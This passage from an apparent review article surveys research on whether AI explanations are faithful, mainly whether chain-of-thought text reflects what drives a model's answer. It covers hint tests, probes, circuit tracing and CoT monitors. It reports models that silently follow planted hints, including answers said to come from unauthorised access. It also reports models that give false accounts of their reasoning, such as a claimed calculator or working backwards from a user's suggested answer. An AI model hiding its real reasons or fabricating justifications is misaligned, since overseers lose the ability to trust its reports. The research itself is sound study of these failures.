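Deleting words did best here partly because a single word determined the response. If a film review contained both "dreadful" and "awful", and either was enough for a negative verdict, deleting just one of them would change nothing, so both would score zero.

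The image results give more support for using heatmaps in validation. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background was unrelated to the shape, three methods placed about 95% of the importance inside the shape. When certain backgrounds usually went with certain shapes, which gave the networks a shortcut, the share dropped to about half. The networks with the shortcut averaged 93% on their own test sets, compared with 86% for the others, so the heatmaps could have raised suspicion of a problem that was not visible in the test scores.

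The warning was weaker for vision transformers, a newer design. The share inside the shape was about 70% without the shortcut and between 49% and 58% with it. Because these networks learned from data, nobody knows how much of the 30% outside the shape came from real use of the background and how much from error in the heatmap. In both cases, the comparison also required averaging over many images and knowing exactly where the shape was.

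Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, address the main weakness of pixel-flipping. They use computer-generated birds with separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training data includes birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings resembles what the network was trained on. The importance of the wings is the network's output for the whole bird minus its output for the same bird without wings. This difference measures how much the network relies on the wings, even if it shouldn't. The researchers applied this approach to silhouettes, tables of numbers and measurements over time, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

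Their results still depend on how they define importance, which in the tables is the effect of lowering one feature by a hundredth of its range. A method that compares the input with a baseline of zero measures something else, and may score badly for that reason alone. Anyone judging whether a list of important features looks reasonable has the same problem, because an importance score of 0 for income may be exactly right about the distance from the baseline but quite wrong about the effect of a pay rise.

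## Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Unlike a heatmap, a chain of thought comes from the model itself, and many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

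They are right only if the answer depends on the text, which experimenters can test by changing either the text or the question.

### How text can carry a calculation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the model runs once over the question and everything it has written so far, then adds the result to the end. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

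Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means adding a token at the end. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. Models do store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute all of them from the text.

Each run can do only a limited amount of calculation. A model that can't solve a problem in one run has to write intermediate results into the text, where later runs can use them. Once it has written "the third side is 13 cm", it can add 5, 12 and 13 without working out the 13 again.

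*Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)* argues that this matters most for reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. That training mainly rewards the final answer, so the text can take whatever form helps the model reach it. But when a user asks an ordinary model to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of the model's output.

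But text can come before an answer without affecting it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought might be unfaithful. The answer may be settled before the model writes any reasoning, as with the model that recalled the triangle's perimeter. The model may do useful computation while generating the text without writing it down, in which case any text of the same length would help as much. Or the wording may carry information that people can't see, for instance if "so" pointed to one answer and "therefore" to another.

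### Four ways of changing the text

Lanham and colleagues tested these possibilities on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, and the chains averaged four sentences each. The model is now very old, but researchers still use versions of the tests.

In the first test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and also removed it completely, then asked for the answer. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without any reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

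In the second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the chain and let the model continue. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The original chain correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model continued to 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model had followed the altered chain rather than the question.

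The table shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
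| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 7% | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| School science, harder (ARC) | 5% | 11% | 88% | 90% |
| School science, easier (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed many answers to the logic questions but barely improved accuracy, so a chain of thought can drive the answer without making it more likely to be correct.

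Inserting mistakes into the reasoning also changed more answers than cutting text from it did, on every set of questions. Cutting the text shows only whether the model needs it. A model that could answer a question without the text may still use it, and inserting a mistake can reveal this by showing whether the model follows the faulty reasoning. A cutting test can therefore make the text look less influential than it is.

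The other two tests checked whether reasoning helped because the model did unwritten work during the extra steps, or because the wording carried hidden information. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, which gave the model extra steps without any written reasoning. Accuracy didn't improve, and it fell slightly on some questions. They also had a model reword the beginning of each chain before the reasoning continued, and performance stayed about the same. Neither explanation seemed to account for why reasoning helped this model. The dots are weaker evidence than the rewording, though, because nobody had trained the model to calculate while producing dots.

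In most of the tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning, probably because a larger model can answer more questions without writing out the steps. This makes it harder to validate a model by reading its reasoning, because a chain of thought that one model needs to reach the answer may be unnecessary for its successor, even if the two texts look the same.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran a simpler version of the cutting test on newer models. Each model answered 100 grade-school math problems with written reasoning, then answered the same problems with only a number. The two answers differed for 54% of problems with GPT-5.2, 44% with DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% with Gemini 3 Flash. With 100 problems, each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points.

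Mehta counts every difference as a sign of faithful reasoning, even if the reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one. The matching answers are also ambiguous, since a model may have used reasoning it didn't need. But they do show that these models could often solve the problem without writing anything, so a correct derivation didn't prove that the model needed one.

### Planting a hint

The hint test changes the question instead of the reasoning. An experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with a suggested answer added. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

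Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported results of this test for two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had followed 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included answers obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, some at graduate level, with and without six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by one of the five hints in the table. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged the hint as a reason.

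| Hint | What the question included | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A claim that a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag labelled as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading system | A statement that the automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | A statement that this answer came from a database opened without permission | 79.4% |

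The sixth hint was to put the suggested answer first in the list. It added no words and rarely changed an answer, so Young left it out of this comparison.

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints they followed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models, for example, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

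DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young points out that the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, and that the one about unauthorised access told the model to use the information. An instruction like that is harder to follow without mentioning it. The hosted version of R1 may also have changed, and the judges applied different criteria.

There could be errors in the other direction too. Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without a hint. A model that was about equally likely to give either of two answers might have switched by chance, in which case its reasoning correctly left out the hint.

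### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

Reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user, which may include its own explanation. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)*, Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, searching the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
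|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

With GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the reasoning chains contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did. The gap was much smaller with Qwen3.5-27B, where only 19.6% of cases had the words in the reasoning but not in the answer. Someone who reads only the explanation in the final answer would miss most of these hints. This is a practical problem because several companies show users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

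The word search was crude because it included words such as "consistent" for the consistency hint and "source" for the metadata hint, which also appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint. So the true share of cases in which neither text acknowledged the hint could well be higher than 11.8%.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure from tests on 11 models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models' responses mentioned 20.7% of the hints. But this figure includes questions where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. For example, one question asked what GDP stands for and had a tag endorsing "General Development Plan". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without mentioning the tag, which isn't unfaithful because the tag didn't determine the answer.

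When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and deliberately left them out. Answers to a leading question are poor evidence of that, and Mehta concedes that the wording may have inflated the figure. The models may have found the hints only by rereading the question, which was still in the conversation.

Telling models at the start to check for hints and report them also caused problems. In Mehta's tests, models given this instruction appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of trials that contained none. That figure is uncertain because the automatic search looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. In another experiment, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made models more likely to follow the false hints.

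### What counts as acknowledging a hint

How researchers classify thousands of chains of thought affects the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from *Lie to Me*. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three language models vote on any chain without a match. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the answer depended on the hint or the text merely mentioned it.

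| Model | Phrase search | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models for faithfulness according to the second classifier but seventh according to Claude. OLMo-3.1-32B moved the other way, from ninth to third. A developer using faithfulness rates to choose a model with trustworthy reasoning might therefore choose differently depending on the classifier.

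The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion. The second classifier found that 97.3% of chains acknowledged it, and Claude found 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but two classifiers with those rates would agree on about 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, only the second classifier counted the chain as faithful. The reverse happened twice.

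Suppose a chain of thought begins "The professor thinks it's B, but let me check", argues for B and concludes "B". It mentions the hint but presents the argument as the reason. The mention is enough to warn a reviewer who is looking for suspicious influences, but the explanation may mislead one who wants to know why the model answered B, because the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion. The two standards suit different purposes, and Young doesn't claim that either is correct.

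All three classifiers judge from the text what the answer depends on, without testing it, and Young had no human labels to check them against. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness means little without knowing which classifier and hint wording were used.

### Contradictory answers without any hint

Hint tests involve an unusual situation, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes.

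One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model again answered no, this time explaining that "south of" isn't meaningful for places so far apart. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

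In 200 attempts at each question, the model correctly answered no to the first 99% of the time. It also answered no to the second 63% of the time, but the correct answer was yes, so it was right 37% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the version where that lean favoured the wrong answer.

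Among the models in use at the time, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% in its ordinary mode and 0.04%, or two pairs, when it reasoned at length first. DeepSeek R1's rate was 0.37%. But Claude's rate rose slightly when the researchers let it write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the smaller limit, it had often declined to answer for lack of information, and with the larger one it made up reasons for an answer.

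The contradictions might arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from those facts. This could account for many of the unfaithful pairs, since in the typical model 52% of them involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the false facts tended to appear only where they supported the favoured answer. In another 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers also found signs of a bias toward one answer inside the network before the reasoning began.

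Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Removing them lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, which could account for some or all of the lowest rates but not for a rate of 13%.

The test behind the 0.04% rate detects only a strong lean towards yes or no, so the other 99.96% of the reasoning was not necessarily faithful. A model that passes could be relying on many other things that its reasoning leaves out. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* criticises hint tests for the same narrowness, because they plant one known cue and look for one kind of behaviour. Its experiments change other details of a question to test whether the answer changes as the explanation would suggest. They found more varied failures, including reasoning that left out important parts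 of a decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for certifying one. A bad argument is a reason to distrust the answer, but even when the argument is good, the model might have argued just as well for the opposite answer.

### Leaving out a reason and making one up

Some researchers think these results are weaker evidence against written reasoning than they seem. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor is incomplete, but what it does include may still have led to the answer.

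*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a model writes reasoning because it helps to produce an answer, and that a sentence disclosing an influence may not help. Reasoning often reaches a point where it could go either way, and a hint can sway the choice. The rest of the text then builds on that choice and helps to produce the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2026)* offers evidence for this. Many of the chains that fail the hint test, and more than half in some models, pass other tests of faithfulness. The researchers also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the part that doesn't. In the simplest form of this analysis, an experimenter takes the reasoning a model wrote with the hint and attaches it to the question without the hint. If the model still gives the hinted answer,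 the text was enough to produce it. The study found that hints could act through the text even when the text never mentioned them.

It also found that a larger computing budget raised the share of hints mentioned, to as much as 90% in some settings, and suggests that tight length limits explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness. They can't explain all of it, because in Anthropic's tests the chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

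When a chain of thought leaves out an influence, a reader validating the model lacks information they need to predict its next answer. If the professor's hint sways the model towards B, the reader can check whether its argument for B is sound, but they can't see that it would have argued for C if the professor had preferred C.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found invented facts. Some models gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which answer the date had to support. Invented facts are in one way easier to deal with than omissions, because a reader can look up a release date but wouldn't know from the text to look for a professor it doesn't mention.

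In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist defends chain of thought on different grounds, arguing that other explanation methods have similar trouble with faithfulness and produce less expressive output. The results for feature attribution support the first point. But a chain of thought is easier to read than a heatmap, and also more likely to persuade people when it is wrong.

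### When the model needs the text

A stronger reply is that the hints in most of these tests simply state an answer, so a model can use one in a single run without writing anything about it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that we can therefore learn little from the results of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* about plans or calculations too long for a model to complete without writing them down.

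Anthropic's researchers also found that the models were less faithful on harder questions. The hints were still as easy to use on those questions, so this finding need not contradict the previous point.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the difficulty of the hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong ten times out of ten, with whole-number answers that were hard to guess. For each problem, they gave the model one of 131 hints about the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the hint.

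One clue was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the emails, adding 4 to the pasta's original length gives the answer to the mathematics problem. The model had to work out 8 + 3 = 11, then 11 + 4 = 15. METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing anything, and classified a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

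METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. Under the strict one, the chain of thought had to acknowledge the clue. Under the relaxed one, it could instead show every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's example, a model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2 and add 7. The dream is made up, so the chain of thought fails the strict test, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

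By the strict definition, the models were unreliable even with complex clues. By the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful chains among the 21,272 in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. This is good evidence that long calculations leave visible traces. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may have encouraged the models to write more about the clues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, by Dhoot, reports a similar pattern in 11 models, which silently followed simple hints but seldom complex ones.

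METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, and asked whether the answer came from a clue. o3 correctly classified 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well when the clue was simple and the chain didn't acknowledge it.

Those rates would still produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chains use a clue. The detector would flag 99 of them, along with about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in five would be right.

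The success with simple clues probably also depended on the problems. When a model can't solve a difficult mathematics problem, a correct answer without a proper derivation looks suspicious, but a plausible argument about whether a salt flat is south of a river is much easier to write. The shortcuts that test sets miss are often simple too, like the water behind the duck. A model may need to write out a long calculation, but it can lean towards "no" without writing that down. The argument from necessity therefore offers the least protection against the faults that are easiest to learn.

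### Text as stored results

Levy and colleagues accept that the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer but deny that this makes it an explanation. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write whatever helped them continue. They might leave out most of their thinking or use abbreviations only they understood.

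Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number comes from multiplying and adding earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 gets the next number as follows:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but they don't show how it combines them. A program that looked up each number in a table would write the same sequence. Another program might add 10 to each intermediate number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and still report 42. A reader would misunderstand all five numbers, even though the result depends on them.

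METR's researchers argue that a model must represent necessary reasoning somewhere in the text, but they too concede that nothing guarantees people will be able to understand it. In their experiments, people and other models could usually understand it.

Levy and colleagues go further and state as a general fact that written reasoning isn't a faithful explanation. The experiments they cite show that it can omit influences and that models sometimes disregard what they have written, but not that it is always unfaithful. In the television example, changing a number in the model's text changed its answer, so the model was using that number. A reader of that reasoning would have correctly understood where the 6% came from, even without seeing how the model did the multiplication.

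## Whether written reasoning matches what happens inside the network

In the television example, the network did the multiplication internally, so a reader of the text couldn't follow it. To check steps like that, researchers compare the text with the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce as they process each token.

Researchers mainly use two methods, probes and circuit tracing, to compare a model's written reasoning with what happens inside the network. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts something, such as the model's final answer, from the network's activations. Circuit tracing breaks down a single output into the internal steps that led to it. Researchers then alter a step to see whether the output changes.

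### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple probe. They gave yes-or-no questions to five small language models and recorded the activations at the last token before the chain of thought. They then averaged the activations for the questions that a model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

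w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

If the averages for two units were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", w would be (2, −1). High activity in the first unit and low activity in the second would count towards "yes". Real models have thousands of units at each layer.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model tested, including the probe's AUC for ranking "yes" questions above "no" ones.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
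|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the model worked out more of those answers while writing. But on anachronisms, reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, even though the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began.

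### Reasoning for show

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from incomplete chains of thought in three ways:

- applying a probe to the activations so far
- cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer immediately
- asking another language model, the monitor, whether the text so far pointed to an answer

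If the first two methods can predict the model's final answer long before the monitor can, the model seems undecided in the text when its answer is already predictable. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

Their probe combined activations from all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weight most heavily. It predicted DeepSeek R1's answers to four-option exam questions with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain. A probe that used one token at a time reached 32%. When the first type of probe was trained on random labels, it reached 28%, about the same as guessing, which suggests that the original probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

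The results depended heavily on difficulty. The easier questions came from MMLU, the set of exams in 57 subjects, and mostly required recall. On these, the probe was accurate from the start and the monitor caught up later. On the harder questions, which were graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose along with the monitor's.

Boppana and colleagues measured performativity as the average gap between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek R1, it was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the harder science questions. The two scores were much closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so the text can lag behind the activations even on difficult questions.

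One exam question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90% as the model reasoned about an older version of the language. At the 38th step, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. The model's answer could therefore still change after the probe reached 90% confidence, so reasoning that leaves an answer unchanged may have been a real check.

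### Signs of a change of mind

Readers might take phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" as signs that a model is really working something out. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label such moments in DeepSeek R1's answers to the exam questions. They then separated the 215 chains in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% from the other 307.

| Written sign, per 100 steps | Confident throughout | Other chains |
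|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Sudden realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | 2.0 | 4.5 |

*Reasoning Theater* says in its abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The table supports a weaker claim, that they were about twice as common per step when the probe was less confident. A single "wait" is therefore modest evidence that the model is really uncertain.

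The timing was also inconsistent. On the exam questions, DeepSeek R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches of ten steps. This didn't hold on the science questions, and with GPT-OSS the written sign of reconsidering sometimes seemed to come before the shift. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted, so they can't show whether the words follow the change of mind or help cause it.

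The evidence is firmer that models often write more than they need to. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. On the exam questions, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens. Even on hard problems, much of the text a reviewer would check may come after the answer is predictable.

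### What a probe detects

A model about to write "B" must have something in its activations that leads to "B", whether or not B will be its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether probes pick up this signal. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% from guessing. A probe trained to predict the final answer at the same point was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% from guessing.

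Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they used a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* on exam questions, with the model Qwen3-8B. The probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option mentioned, even before the model had written any option letter. This supports Boppana and colleagues' reading of their results. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they can't tell what reversed the result. They conclude that predicting an answer from activations doesn't by itself show when the model settled on it.

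A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a network's activations might encode that a question mentions Paris without this affecting the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations. Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to them while the model was writing, to push it towards "yes" or "no". This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than adding vectors of the same size in random directions.

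Models sometimes changed their reasoning to fit the answer they were pushed towards. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew its conclusion from that. In other cases, models stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. A reader checking only whether each step follows would catch the second kind of failure but not the first.

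Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on reasoning models deciding whether to use a software tool. Shifting the models' activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

These experiments show that a model can write reasons for a decision imposed on it, but they are weaker evidence that it normally decides before it writes them. Cox and colleagues kept pushing until the model had given its answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly. Pushing also flipped few answers in the one reasoning model they tried.

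### Tracing a calculation

A probe can show that an answer is present in the activations, but not how the model reached it. Circuit tracing is a method for recovering those steps. The main obstacle is that a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original network using millions of components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike the input features discussed earlier, such as age or asthma, these features are inside the model. People can often name what they respond to, such as "Texas" or "numbers ending in 6".

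For one prompt and one output token, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to the features after it. They discard the weak links, which leaves a graph running from the prompt to the output. Since the graph describes the replacement model, Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies to it. The researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

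Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

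The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", the text would have described one route to the answer and left out the other. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, cites a study in which models did almost three times worse on such questions once the researchers removed the cases that allowed a shortcut.

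### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This explanation is valid and plausible, but it doesn't match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

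To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", and the model confidently answered 98. That answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. But the features for the rough estimate hardly changed when the researchers disrupted the last-digit calculation, which is better evidence against carrying because carrying would make the tens depend on the ones.

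The mismatch makes mistakes harder to predict. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit might sometimes be off by ten, if its estimate falls closer to 85 than to 95. Someone who believed the model's explanation would have no particular reason to look for that error.

The example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it may seem. The model gave its answer first and explained it only when asked, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to the answer.

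### Three pieces of written arithmetic

Lindsey and colleagues also studied arithmetic examples in which the reasoning came before the answer. They asked the same model to solve problems in steps and traced how it produced one of the intermediate numbers.

| Number the model needed | What it wrote | What the trace showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | 0.8, with correct steps | It found the square root of 64 |
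| Cosine of 23,423 | A value, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, for a user who suggested that the final answer was 4 | 0.8, then 5 × 0.8 = 4 | It divided the suggested 4 by 5 |

The traced part of the first chain of thought was faithful. In the second, the claim about a calculator was false because the model had no access to one. In the third, the model worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate number that would lead to it.

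A reader would find it hard to fault the third text. Five times 0.8 is 4, and if the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, which is close enough to 0.8 that a rough check of the first step might not raise suspicion.

The trace lets researchers test this explanation. If the model had calculated the cosine, suppressing the features for the user's 4 should not have changed the 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. When they added suggestions to the square-root problem, the model still got the right answer, though its text showed some second-guessing.

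Changing the suggestion is a hint test, which needs no access to the network. That test alone would have been enough to show that the model was following the user. The trace also showed how the model did so.

### What a trace leaves out

These examples are among the best known in the debate about written reasoning, but they are few, short and selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also analysed the arithmetic examples with a clear guess about what they would find, which a reviewer looking for an unknown fault would not have.

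Part of the problem is that the replacement model is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the graphs contain "error nodes" that stand for activity nobody can interpret. A calculation could be hidden in that activity, so Lindsey and colleagues don't rule out that the model did something useful to estimate the cosine, such as favouring values that cosines often take.

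The method also doesn't explain why the network moves information from one token to another. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answered "B". The graph showed that it chose B because features marked B as the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes some graphs "essentially useless". The gap also affects the cosine example, since the graph can't show why the model turned to the user's suggestion.

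Finally, each graph explains one token, while a reasoning model may write thousands. Tracing can settle a question about one suspicious step, but checking every step of every chain by hand would be impractical.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning automatically

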